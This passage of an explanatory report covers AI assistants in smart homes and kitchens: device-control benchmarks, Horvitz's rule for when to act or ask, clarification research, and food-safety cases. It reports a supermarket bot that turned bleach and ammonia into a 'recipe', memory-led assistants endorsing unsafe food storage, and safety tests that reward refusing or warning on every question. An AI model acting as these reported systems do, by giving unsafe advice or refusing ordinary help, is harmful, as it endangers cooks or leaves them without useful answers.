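| Rule for later | 64.0 | 68.7 | 49.3 | 21.3 |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 88.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 65.0 |
| Remembered preference | 86.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 |
| Question about the home | 88.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 |
| All tasks | 85.2 | 84.1 | 79.6 | 56.5 |

Even the best model failed about one task in seven. A household would probably see fewer failures, because the researchers gave extra weight to complicated requests and most of what people say to a speaker is closer to "turn on the lamp". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. But a manufacturer may choose a small model because it is cheap to run, and one such model, Qwen3.5-4B, failed almost a third of the single commands. The benchmark compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show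 whether a person with an app and 135 devices would do better.

An assistant risks choosing the wrong devices mainly when a request describes them without naming them. One task was to turn on the fans and air conditioners in every room with humidity above 60%, except the hallway. The model had to read the sensors, pick the rooms and apply the exception. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 87.3% of single commands but only 52.8% of requests like this one.

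The researchers also report that every model they examined did worse in larger homes, where there are more devices to mix up. The size of the effect is unclear because their figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot all be right. They report that, when it worked from a summary of the home, its score fell from 95.3% to 83.8% as homes got larger, but they give its average across all homes as 83.5%, which is lower than both.

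An earlier benchmark, HomeBench (2025), focused on impossible requests. Its hardest category mixes possible and impossible instructions in one request, such as turning on a lamp and closing the blinds in a room that has no blinds. The assistant should turn on the lamp and say that there are no blinds, but a bad one may close the blinds in the next room instead. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez cite a success rate of 38% for the best model in the original test.

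They gave 250 of these requests to newer models, and several scored between 86 and 90. It is tempting to read this as a jump from 38% to 90%, but the two numbers measure different things. The newer one is an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision (the share of the commands sent that were right) with recall (the share of the right commands that the assistant sent):

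F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a request calls for five commands, and the assistant gets four right and replaces the fifth with a wrong one. Precision and recall are both 0.8, so F1 is also 0.8. If success means getting the whole request right, the same answer scores zero. The newer models are very likely better, but these figures don't show by how much. The strict measure is the relevant one for washing a jersey, because the right cycle at the wrong temperature can still ruin it.

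The same researchers wrote a 25-case test of what assistants do when something in the home goes wrong, such as two sensors disagreeing or the internet connection failing. GPT-5 mini scored about 44, compared with 86 on the mixed requests. The exact number means little with so few cases, but every model did poorly.

Failure to ask is harder to isolate. *SMH-Bench* includes complaints such as a dining room that feels like a steamer, where the assistant may either cool the room or, if the state of the home doesn't make the right action clear, ask what the speaker wants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of the ambiguous requests when it had to answer in a single step from a summary, and 91.3% when it could inspect the home first. Inspection resolves some apparent ambiguity, since there is little to ask about if a room has only one device that cools. DeepSeek-V3.2, working from a summary, often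 acted on too little information. The 91.3% includes requests that needed no question, so it doesn't show that the model asked whenever it should have. How readily an assistant should ask is a separate problem, and depends on how serious a mistake would be.

To catch unwanted side effects, the testers failed any run in which a device unrelated to the request changed state. This rule is sensible, and stricter than checking only whether the requested change happened, but they do not report how many runs failed because of it. A model that forgot one of six fans and a model that turned on all six but also opened the curtains both count as one failure, although the second might bother people more. *SMH-Bench* describes two other 2026 benchmarks that cover related problems. SimuHome has 600 tasks in a simulated home that models the passage of time, and SmartBench deals with abnormal device states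 and safety.

The models did worst on rules that run later, such as turning on the hallway and stair lights whenever a sensor detects movement in certain rooms. A rule counted as correct only if both its trigger and its action were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 36% of these rules wrong. GPT-5.4 got about a third wrong when it worked from a summary and about half wrong when it looked things up step by step, possibly because an early mistake carries through the later steps.

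An error in a rule matters more than an error in a single command. If an assistant turns on the wrong lamp, the person who asked is usually there to see it. A bad rule does nothing until its trigger occurs, which may be when the user is asleep or away, and it can go off repeatedly. Someone who describes a heating schedule aloud and saves the draft without reading it may not realize that the model has set different limits from the ones she described. Reading the draft is therefore necessary, at least with models of this strength.

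### When the request depends on last week

An assistant can carry out some requests only if it remembers earlier ones. To follow "Set it the way I had it", it must identify the device and recall the speaker's earlier setting. In *Trust Your Memory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Midea built a benchmark for such cases, MemHome, from anonymised records of people talking to a home assistant in Chinese. In its 389 test cases, set in homes with about 117 devices on average, a model must use a stored preference, add or delete one, or leave memory alone.

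Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the large general models, with 78.7% correct, and GPT-5 got 73.3%. Both are older than the models in the *SMH-Bench* table. Besides forgetting, both models also made mistakes on requests that didn't call for memory. In 53 cases the right response was to carry out the request without drawing on memory or changing it, and each model got 14 of these wrong.

The scores fell to 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.2% for GPT-5 on a second set of tests, which follow real conversations over 11 days on average. Preferences change over that time, and the model has to track which ones still apply.

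Guo and colleagues also trained smaller models to do better. Their method scores each practice answer 1 or 0 on three points: whether the device and settings are right, whether the logic matches the request, and whether the model avoided storing or using things it should not. The training software multiplies the three scores, so a command with the right machine but the wrong temperature gets a zero for its content.

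"When turning on the washing machine, set the water to 40 degrees" sets a rule for every future wash, while "turn on the washing machine and set the water to 40 degrees" is an order for this one. A model that confuses the two still gets nearly every word right. When the researchers added the three scores instead of multiplying them, which gave partly correct answers some credit, accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points.

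The larger of the two models they trained scored 74% on MemHome, about 15 points more than the same model with an existing memory system. Its score on the long conversations is unclear because the paper reports 78% in the text and 53% in the table. The researchers then tested the method in a commercial home assistant for a month, and the rate of completed tasks rose by 1.34% across millions of requests. They don't describe the version they compared it with, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but much of the difference is probably because people rarely ask for something that depends on memory.

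## When an assistant should act, ask or do nothing

Even an assistant that interprets most requests correctly will sometimes be unsure what the user wants. It can act on its best guess, ask a question or do nothing. Horvitz (1999) gave a rule for choosing among the three in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the email a user had open and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it opened her calendar, asked whether she wanted the calendar opened, or waited.

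### The rule

Suppose a woman walks into a dim living room, and the assistant could turn on the lamp. Let p be the probability that she wants it on. B is the benefit of turning it on if she does, and C is the cost of turning it on if she doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. (Horvitz gave each of the four possible outcomes its own value, and B and C are differences between those values.) On average, acting is worth

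pB − (1 − p)C

and doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is therefore better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C)

If B and C are equal, the assistant should act whenever the user more likely than not wants the lamp on. If a mistake does a hundred times as much harm as a success does good, the assistant should act only when the probability that she wants the lamp on is above 100/101, or about 99%. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it.

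Now suppose the assistant can ask first. The question costs her a small amount of time and attention, a, and she always answers correctly. If she says yes, the assistant acts and she gains B, and if she says no, nothing happens. Asking is worth pB − a on average. It beats doing nothing when pB > a, or p > a/B. It beats acting when pB − a > pB − (1 − p)C, which simplifies to (1 − p)C > a, or p < 1 − a/C. So asking is best when

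a/B < p < 1 − a/C

The assistant should do nothing below that range and act above it. The table uses B = 1 and a = 0.2, so the burden of a question is a fifth of the value of a correct action.

| Device | C | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | p below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | p above 0.8 |
| Lamp with instant undo | 0.25 | p below 0.2 | Never | p above 0.2 |
| Oven | 100 | p below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.998 | p above 0.998 |

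These numbers are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the values. If she can turn the lamp off with a word, a wrong guess bothers her so little that asking is never the better choice. The two limits meet at 0.2, where asking is at best as good as acting or doing nothing. With the oven, the assistant should ask unless it is almost certain. If it couldn't ask, it could heat the oven at 99.0% confidence, so being able to ask raises the confidence it needs before acting.

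The assistant can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user pick the day. An oven assistant could display 200 °C but keep the heat off until someone pressed start, which would keep some of the benefit and remove most of the risk.

### Whether people follow it

People seem to make a similar trade-off, though not a precise one. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to imagine receiving instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask which cabinet, or just to open one. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher when there was more than one cabinet, but no higher with three than with two. That fits the rule, since a one-in-two chance and a one-in-three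 chance of opening the right cabinet can both fall in the range where asking is best.

The researchers also varied how serious a mistake would be, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Higher stakes made people more inclined to ask, but the estimated effect was only 4.5 points. Perhaps asking a friend in the same room takes so little effort that people do it even when little is at stake.

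In the building task in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), human builders often acted on vague phrases such as "the same thing" and fixed the result afterwards, whereas a language model asked first. Acting first makes sense if the repair is quick, but one builder found out only later that a lot of work had to be mirrored.

### When the assistant's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if p is reliable. An assistant is well *calibrated* if it is right about 90% of the times it reports 90% confidence. If it reports 99.9% for the oven when the true figure is 95%, it heats the oven without asking. The average result is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, compared with 0.75 for asking. A similar error with the lamp does little damage, so calibration matters most for the devices that can do the most harm.

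In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule related to Horvitz's, in which a language model estimates how much an answer to its question would improve its final choice and subtracts a penalty for asking. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the rule to guess animals, diagnose illnesses, recommend flights and shop online. The models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for illnesses, where the researchers had made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess.

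The method still matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence reached a fixed level, but no single level worked everywhere. In the combined animal and illness test with Gemini, the best level was 0.9 when each question deducted 0.01 points and 0.5 when it deducted 0.10. At a penalty of 0.20, it was best to ask nothing. The new method did worse than these alternatives at the two highest penalties because it didn't cut back enough on questions.

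A company can improve calibration by comparing its assistant's confidence with what users later accepted or reversed. That works for lamps, because people switch them many times a day. If an assistant makes one mistake with the oven in every 500 attempts, a family that uses the oven 250 times a year would see a mistake about every two years. Only a manufacturer with records from many homes could check that error rate, and the average might not hold in a particular kitchen. Until somebody has checked it, it is sensible for the assistant to ask every time before operating the oven.

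### When the user says yes without reading

The derivation assumed correct answers, but people sometimes approve things by reflex. Let r be the probability that the user says yes to an action she does not want. Asking is then worth pB − (1 − p)rC − a, and the range in which it is best becomes

(a + rC)/(B + rC) < p < 1 − a/((1 − r)C)

If she wrongly approves one unwanted action in ten, the range of probabilities in which the assistant should ask about the lamp shrinks slightly, from 0.2–0.8 to about 0.27–0.78. For the oven, the lower limit rises from 0.2 to 0.93. A mistaken approval would do so much harm that the assistant should not offer to heat the oven unless it is already fairly sure she wants it. If she approves everything, asking is always worse than acting, because it leads to the same action and also wastes her time.

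One remedy is to ask a question she can't answer without thinking, such as what temperature she wants. Another is to ask less about things that don't matter. If thirty questions about lamps teach her to say yes automatically, they make the thirty-first, about the oven, less safe. Each lamp question would then do harm beyond the time it takes to answer. Dong and colleagues assigned the same penalty to every question, a simplification they acknowledge.

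### Rare disasters and other people

C is an average over everything that could go wrong, and a very rare event can make up nearly all of it. Suppose that heating an oven nobody wanted usually costs 1 in wasted electricity, but occasionally starts a fire that costs a million. If a fire starts once in 100,000 times, C is about 11 and the assistant may act when it is more than 98.2% sure the user wants the oven on. C rises to about 101 if a fire starts once in 10,000 times, and to about 1,001 if it starts once in 1,000, which raises the limit to 99.98%. Hardly anyone could say which of these frequencies is right for a given kitchen.

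The uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because an assistant without a tested confidence of at least 98% should ask in all three cases. A more serious problem is that a fire can also start when the user wants the oven on. The woman on the bus wanted dinner, but that didn't make it safer to heat an oven in an empty flat. If the average fire damage is 100 whether or not she wants the heat, turning on the oven when she wants it is worth 1 − 100 = −99, so her approval doesn't help. The assistant would have to ask about the hazard instead, for example whether there is a plastic tray in the oven. If she can't know the answer from the bus, it should leave the heat off.

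The same arithmetic can favour more delegation. Suppose a user may have forgotten to turn off the oven, and let p be the probability that they did. Turning it off has a value of 100 if they forgot and −1 if they didn't, because it would spoil a roast. The assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.002 and 0.8. If nobody answers, it should turn the oven off whenever p is above about 1%. LookOut withdrew its offer when the user didn't respond, which is considerate in a calendar assistant but would be dangerous with an oven.

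An action can also harm people the assistant doesn't ask. Suppose the woman wants the bedroom lamp on, which is worth 1 to her, but it would wake her partner, a loss of 2 to him. Turning it on makes the household worse off even if p is 1, and asking her only establishes what she wants. The rule can include his loss, but the assistant has to learn of it from him or from a limit the household agreed on earlier. It also matters who sets the values. LookOut let its user set them or the thresholds directly, which was reasonable when only her own calendar was at stake, but in a shared bedroom the person with the app could give her partner's sleep a value of zero.

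### When the choice itself matters

The rule counts only the nuisance of a question and the information it provides, but the six users in the 2024 voice-assistant experiment wanted the assistant to ask even when the answer seemed obvious. Let v be the value a person puts on being asked. The net nuisance of a question is then a − v, and if v is greater than a, asking is better than acting even when the assistant is completely certain of the answer. If someone enjoys planning dinner, an assistant that always guesses right could still be wrong to act without asking. For a tired parent, v may be negative, and the assistant should ask less.

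This repair keeps the rule but makes it harder to test, because a large enough v would justify any number of questions. Someone would have to measure v for each person and each kind of choice. The repair also treats all questions as equally good, although an open question about dinner leaves her more of the choice than a request to approve the chicken.

Giving choice a numerical value also means that enough convenience can outweigh it. That seems fine for lamps, but it is much less acceptable for whether a vegetarian eats meat, which is hers to decide however much time the assistant would save. Dong and colleagues likewise leave some things out of their formula, such as a user's freedom to refuse a question and go ahead on her own judgement. The rule works best for choices that people are willing to give up to save time.

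### Whether language models ask at the right moments

Language models can often recognise an ambiguous question, but they rarely ask the user to clarify it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role with several film versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models caught 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though many also flagged clear questions. When simply given the questions to answer, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, and a wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, so current assistants may behave differently in a kitchen.

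*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spoken requests to simulated homes. Some requests were ambiguous, for example because the home had two bedrooms. The models had to choose the right kind of response, such as asking which room the user meant, confirming a valid request or rejecting a redundant one. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly 31.55% of the time, less often than if it had always given the most common response (37.74%). The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 66.73% of the time, but it failed in 73.0% of the cases where it should have confirmed a valid request. It is unclear how many of those failures were needless questions.

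Telling a model to ask more questions is easy but doesn't work well. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), which used data-analysis tasks, instructions that encouraged questions led models to ask about tasks that were already clear. More restrictive instructions reduced the needless questions, but the models then often chose an interpretation without asking when they should have asked. The wording changed how often the models asked without making them much better at telling clear tasks from ambiguous ones.

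Training may do more to improve an assistant's judgement of when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model trained to seek clarification, which it did for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, the model correctly judged whether a question was necessary 83.95% of the time. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in accuracy, so the number of questions is a poor guide to their quality. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a question as worthwhile only if the answer would change the result. For example, there is no point in asking which of two lamps the user means if both share a switch.

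*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to Horvitz's rule. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates possible answers to a question, estimates how much better its action would be after each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

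In simulated cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for someone whose preferences the assistant didn't know, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked, so asking more questions did not always satisfy more preferences.

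More than two in five preferences still went unmet, and the score weighted them all equally. "Use non-dairy milk" counted as much as "serve beverages first", although the milk preference could reflect an allergy. An assistant for real kitchens would have to give the two very different values of C.

In a separate question-answering test, the researchers let the simulated user correct the assistant after it had answered. REVOIR asked fewer questions, as the rule predicts when mistakes are easy to fix, while the other methods asked more. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above a low setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, apparently because it used the extra effort to compose an answer.

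All the users in these tests were simulated, so the results may not hold for real people. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) used simulated people to try to reproduce a one-week study of when people at home would agree to talk to a smart speaker. The simulated people agreed at different rates from the real ones, although the match was better during activities that needed concentration.

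### How people take help they did not ask for

Unrequested help can be less disruptive than help people have to request. In *LlamaPIE*, Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words through a headset when the wearer seems to need them. In their study, fifteen people read a short text and then answered questions about it in conversation.

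| | No help | Whispered unasked | ChatGPT on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Seconds before answering | 3.29 | 4.89 | 13.38 |
| Disruption, from 1 to 5 | – | 2.4 | 4.73 |

The two kinds of help were about equally accurate, but stopping to consult ChatGPT held up the conversation. The whispering assistant did well partly because the wearer could ignore a bad whisper, so C was small. She could not so easily ignore an assistant that changed the volume of her hearing aids mid-sentence. The test also suited the whispering assistant, since people had just read facts that it could supply in a word or two.

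In less structured tasks, people often ignore or miss an assistant's help. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 times that an assistant stepped in while people were writing software. People used the help 53.3% of the time, were disrupted by it 12.1% of the time, and ignored or missed it the rest of the time. It worked best at natural breaks, such as after a change of several lines (73.1%) or when the user ran the program (66.7%). Horvitz had similarly found that LookOut users wanted more time before an offer of help when the email was longer.

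Asking "Do you need help?" is often a poor compromise between acting and doing nothing. *ProAgent* (2025) is a proactive assistant that uses sensors to follow what its user is doing. The 20 people who tried it preferred getting useful information to being asked whether they wanted any. Nine in ten had never used such an assistant, so they may have liked it partly because it was new. In the rule's terms, information that the user can ignore has a low C, and asking whether to give it may take more attention than the information itself.

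Cooking leaves less room for bad timing. *Proactive Conversational Assistant for Procedural Manual Tasks based on Audio and IMU* (Mahfuz, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that guides someone through making soup, using sound and wrist movements from a smartwatch. It has to speak up if the cook forgets to stir for two minutes, and again when it is time to add the stock. Otherwise it should mostly stay silent. Ordinary language models did this poorly. They repeated themselves and added remarks such as "Let me help you with that", and GPT-5 was long-winded. Further training on simulated conversations raised precision, the share of messages that were called for, by 50% on average across the soup task and a furniture task. But the software that recognised movements sometimes mistook stir-frying for chopping, and an assistant that has lost track of the step will give good advice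 at the wrong time. The paper does not report a trial with people cooking.

In *Pro²Assist* (2026), 95% of 20 participants rated the timing of live step-by-step guidance excellent or acceptable, but it could seem mistimed on short, familiar steps, which they finished before the advice was useful. Experienced cooks would presumably have this problem more often than beginners. Earlier research summarised in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) also found that people differ in how much initiative they welcome from an assistant, and that the same person's tolerance depends on what they are doing and who else is there. A threshold for stepping in that suits someone cooking alone may therefore be wrong when they have guests.

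## Cooking: recipes, allergies and remotely controlled heat

An assistant can choose a meal, check that it is safe to eat, and control the heat. A poor choice of dish rarely does harm. If the safety check fails, nobody may notice until after the meal, because allergens and bacterial toxins often have no taste. Mistakes with heat can become dangerous within minutes, and a fire can also hurt people who aren't eating the meal, such as neighbours.

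A recipe names a dish, implies that the ingredients are safe and gives an oven temperature, so someone who asks an AI assistant for dinner ideas may also delegate the safety check without meaning to. *Cooking Up Risks* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 PwC survey in which 47% of respondents were comfortable using generative AI to plan meals. Google markets Gemini as something to talk to while cooking, and OpenAI has advertised ChatGPT as a "new sous chef", according to the Otago Daily Times.

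### A supermarket's recipe bot

The New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched an early AI recipe tool, the Savey Meal-bot, in June 2023 to help households waste less food. The bot turned three or more leftover ingredients into a recipe. It ran on ChatGPT-3.5, according to TechHQ's *AI recipe generator will leave you gassy*. Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) reported that when user Liam Hehir entered ammonia and bleach, the bot produced a recipe for "aromatic water mix", a drink that would have given off toxic gas. Other customers who entered household products got recipes for "poison bread sandwiches" and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*.

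Hehir had entered the bleach himself, and he told Newshub that only "a real idiot" would make the drink. The bot wrongly treated anything a user typed as food. Restricting it to a list of edible ingredients would have excluded the bleach, but would not have prevented recipes that undercook kidney beans or put almond flour in a cake for someone with a nut allergy, because food safety also depends on how people cook the food and who eats it.

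Pak'nSave warned users that no human had reviewed the recipes and did not claim that they were "suitable for consumption", Gizmodo reported. Cooks had to judge the recipes' safety themselves, without being told what to check. The chain retired the bot in March 2025, after 144,000 visits and about 88,300 recipes, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). A handful of notorious examples out of that many recipes is weak evidence of how often the bot endangered ordinary cooks.

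### Allergies that an assistant remembers but does not use

Niszczota and Rybicka asked an early version of ChatGPT for diets that left out a particular allergen. It usually managed this, but it put almond milk in a nut-free diet, according to the review *Large language models in clinical nutrition*. Another review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*, reports 4 failures in 56 meals, or 7%.

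In that test, the allergy was part of the request. In daily use, the user may have mentioned it weeks earlier, while discussing something else, and the assistant has to recognise unprompted that it matters now. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants with a long-term memory are very bad at this because of how the memory works. The software stores what a user has mentioned as short notes and gives the language model only those that most resemble the current request. "What am I allergic to?" resembles a note about a tree-nut allergy, but a request for a macaron recipe does not, even though macarons contain almond flour. The model therefore never receives the note, although it would probably make the connection if it did.

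The researchers wrote 125 pairs, each with a personal fact and a question whose correct answer depends on it. The pairs cover allergies, medicines and pets, among other topics. The researchers inserted each fact into a long series of conversations, ran 38 more sessions, and then asked directly for the fact before asking the question that depended on it. GPT-5-mini generated the answers. The table shows percentages of the 125 tasks.

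| How the model received the fact | Recalled it when asked | Applied it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Placed beside the question | – | 84.0 |
| In a profile that is always visible | 98.4 | 68.8 |
| Simple similarity search | 97.6 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS, the best of six memory systems at applying facts | 96.8 | 14.4 |
| A-Mem, the best of the six at recalling facts | 100.0 | 9.6 |

A careful user might check her assistant by asking what it knows about her allergies. It would answer correctly, but it might still recommend a food she is allergic to, such as macarons, and she couldn't tell that from its answer.

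These percentages come from cases that Li and colleagues chose because they are hard for a similarity search. They discarded 700 of 1,000 draft tasks because the fact and the question looked too much alike. A request for almond cake would probably retrieve the allergy note, so failures in ordinary kitchens should be less common than in the table. The six systems were research and open-source software rather than Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. GPT-5-mini also graded its own answers.

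The profile that did so well was just a text file of up to 200 lines, which a model updated after each session and the assistant read before every answer. A family's allergies would easily fit in such a file. But keeping a profile doesn't guarantee that the allergies will be recorded. MemoryOS keeps one too, and the important fact rarely got into it. A profile also reduces privacy, because the assistant would handle health information even when someone asks it to turn on a lamp. A household's profile doesn't cover guests. And even when the model was shown the fact, it missed 16% of the connections.

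*Keep It InMind* gives an assistant credit for warnings but doesn't penalize needless ones. Another test, SAGE-Eval, has a similar gap. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reprints its grading instructions, which use the example of whole macadamia nuts, a food children under two should not eat. A model passes if it warns the user, offers a safer alternative or refuses to answer. An assistant that refused every question about feeding toddlers would therefore get full marks, despite being useless to a parent. One that attached a warning to every recipe would also score well, even though cooks would eventually stop reading the warnings.

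### Storage and cooking temperatures

Memory can also make an assistant too confident. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how an agent's memories can lead it to give unsafe advice, describes a user who left soup on the stove overnight and plans to boil it for lunch, as the family has done for decades without any problems. The assistant approves the plan as a traditional method because it has seen similar stories in past conversations. Boiling kills most bacteria, but some leave behind toxins that boiling doesn't destroy. The family may have avoided illness only because those bacteria weren't in the earlier pots. The same test includes agents that treat a lack of past allergy complaints as evidence that a food contains no allergens.

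Luo and colleagues measured how often twelve language models give dangerous answers about food. They used GPT-5 to write 2,124 questions from 356 rules in American food-safety guidance, covering contamination, preparation, temperature, hygiene and storage. On average, the models answered 11.62% of the questions unsafely, with rates ranging from 4.24% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 35.64% for Mistral Small. Disguising the requests raised the average to 25.51%.

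The questions behind those figures came from an imagined user who wanted to hurt someone, and the right response was to refuse. The figures therefore do not measure how often an honest cook would get bad advice. A model could refuse to help a poisoner and still give a cook the wrong temperature for pork. Luo and colleagues also wrote 1,000 innocent questions, but they used these to test whether safety filters would block them needlessly.

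Recipes written by people are a low standard for an assistant to beat. *The Missing Ingredient* (2019) examined 784 recipes from 50 popular blogs, including 479 with meats for which health authorities recommend a final temperature. Only 81 of the 479 suggested using a thermometer. Of the 79 recipes that gave a final temperature, only 48 gave the right one. An assistant that always gave the official figure, such as 74 °C for chicken, would improve on most of these blogs. It could take the number from a fixed table, which is more dependable than a language model's recall. The potential benefit is large, since roughly one person in ten falls ill from food each year, according to World Health Organization figures in *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*. The cook would still have to put the thermometer in the thickest part of the meat.

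### Replacing one ingredient for an allergic guest

Suppose the woman from the bus is making cottage pie for her brother and his new girlfriend, who is allergic to fish. The main ingredients are minced beef and potato, but the recipe also includes a tablespoon of Worcestershire sauce, which traditionally contains anchovies.

An assistant that suggests meals needs to know about the user's allergies and check what each ingredient contains. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent System Driven by LLMs for Meal-Level Personalized Nutrition Management* (2026) describes a research meal planner that did this in a demonstration. When its designers added a seafood allergy to a user's record, it suggested dishes including cottage pie and advised asking for separate fryers and no fish stock, Worcestershire sauce or anchovy sauce. Ordinary chatbots have been less thorough. *Assessment of large language model chatbots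 for hemodialysis meal planning* tested four of them on meal plans for kidney patients. Reviewers found no invented facts, but 20% of Gemini's answers and 70% of Claude's failed to properly describe dishes made of several ingredients. One plan listed Spanish flan without saying what was in it. Without a recipe, a cook may not realize that a dish contains an allergen, such as the anchovies in a cottage pie's Worcestershire sauce.

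The assistant must then choose a replacement. Soy sauce with a little vinegar and sugar would taste fairly similar, but it contains soy and usually wheat, both common allergens. The assistant therefore needs to know everything the guest avoids, not just that she can't have fish. Research on substitution often leaves out this kind of information, according to *A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions* (2025). The recipe recommender in *KERL* (2025) handled most types of dish about equally well but did worse on dairy-free and gluten-free ones, perhaps because milk and wheat are in so many prepared ingredients. Substitution may also make the food worse. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025), recipes that small models had rewritten to avoid an allergen scored lower for quality than ordinary generated recipes, though another language model did the scoring.

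Some of the information needed to avoid an allergen is available only in the kitchen. A few brands of Worcestershire sauce contain no fish, so the cook has to read the label on her own bottle. She also has to check the stock cubes, and only she knows whether she has already crumbled one into the pan or stirred the mince with the spoon from the fish curry. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, which tested ChatGPT on skin allergens rather than food, likewise advised patients to check the chatbot's suggestions against current labels. A phone camera could help with a printed label, but not with sauce in an unmarked jar.

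The girlfriend knows things that the cook and the assistant can't look up, such as whether traces make her ill and whether she avoids shellfish too. A message to her would take a minute. If the assistant asks the cook anything, it should ask what ingredients are listed on the stock cubes, because the cook could approve "cottage pie" without thinking of anchovies. The people who wanted to steer the robot themselves when it made a snack for an allergic child had a point, at least about checking ingredients. Choosing the dish and suggesting a replacement are easier to delegate, as long as somebody reads the labels afterwards.

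### Ovens that came on at night

In 2019, at least three owners of June ovens, which have an app and an internal camera, reported that their ovens had preheated overnight. Two of the ovens were empty, according to SlashGear's *June Smart Ovens Reportedly Preheats Overnight On Its Own*. The third contained roast potatoes that the owner had forgotten the evening before. It came on at 1:20 a.m. and ran at 425 °F (218 °C) for four hours and 32 minutes, according to a Verge report quoted in Techdirt's *Rogue 'Smart' Ovens Again Highlight How Dumb Tech Is Often The Smarter*. The owner said he might never have known the oven had come on if the potatoes had not burnt.

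All three owners denied turning the ovens on. June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, thought customers had set them off by accident from their phones. Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize* reported that the company also blamed the connection to Amazon's Alexa in one case. Whichever explanation is right, the oven would heat up on a stray remote command with nobody in the room.

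June planned two changes, according to The Spoon's *June to release software update to prevent accidental oven preheating*. Owners would be able to turn off remote preheating, but it would stay on by default, so an owner who never opened the settings would get no protection. Later, the oven would use its camera and door sensor to check for food, and stop heating after a while if it found none. That would have helped with the two empty ovens but not with the potatoes, since that oven had food in it. Van Horn said most customers really liked remote preheating, and requiring them to start the oven by hand would have removed the feature along with the danger.

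### Rules for a remotely controlled hob

UL 858, the American safety standard for household electric ranges, takes the stricter course for induction hobs. Its April 2022 revision added rules for remote *closed-loop* cooking. On an ordinary hob, the cook sets a power level. In closed-loop cooking, the cook sets a target temperature, such as 90 °C for a stew, and the hob uses a sensor to adjust its power and hold that temperature. The target can be set from a phone. The *Standards Update Notice* (2023) from Intertek, which tests products against the standard, lists the new clauses without giving reasons for them, but the hazards are fairly easy to infer.

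Clause SA3.7 first requires the user to enable remote operation at the appliance. Otherwise someone with the account password could control a hob whose owner had never wanted remote control. Once the user has given this permission, she may use the remote functions repeatedly, regardless of what anyone does at the hob in between.

A person must also switch on each surface unit by hand, in two steps. A phone in a pocket therefore cannot start one, and whoever does is close enough to see a tea towel lying on the glass. The second step guards against a cat or a sleeve brushing the controls.

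After that, the user may change the settings of a running program remotely, for instance to turn down a stew. The standard also lets her upload a manufacturer's cooking programs, such as one that sears meat and then simmers it. When a setting comes from a remote command, the hob must either display the target or show that it is under remote control. Without either sign, her brother might see a pan barely steaming, assume it will stay that way, and leave a plastic spoon in it just before she turns up the heat.

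Remote operation of a surface unit must be impossible while its local control is off, so someone who turns off a unit to wipe up a spill can rely on it staying off. The standard also caps the temperature setting at 600 °F (316 °C). Cooking oils generally ignite on their own somewhat above that temperature, so the cap leaves a margin against a pan fire. It doesn't prevent burnt food or smoke, and a pan that hot can cause severe burns.

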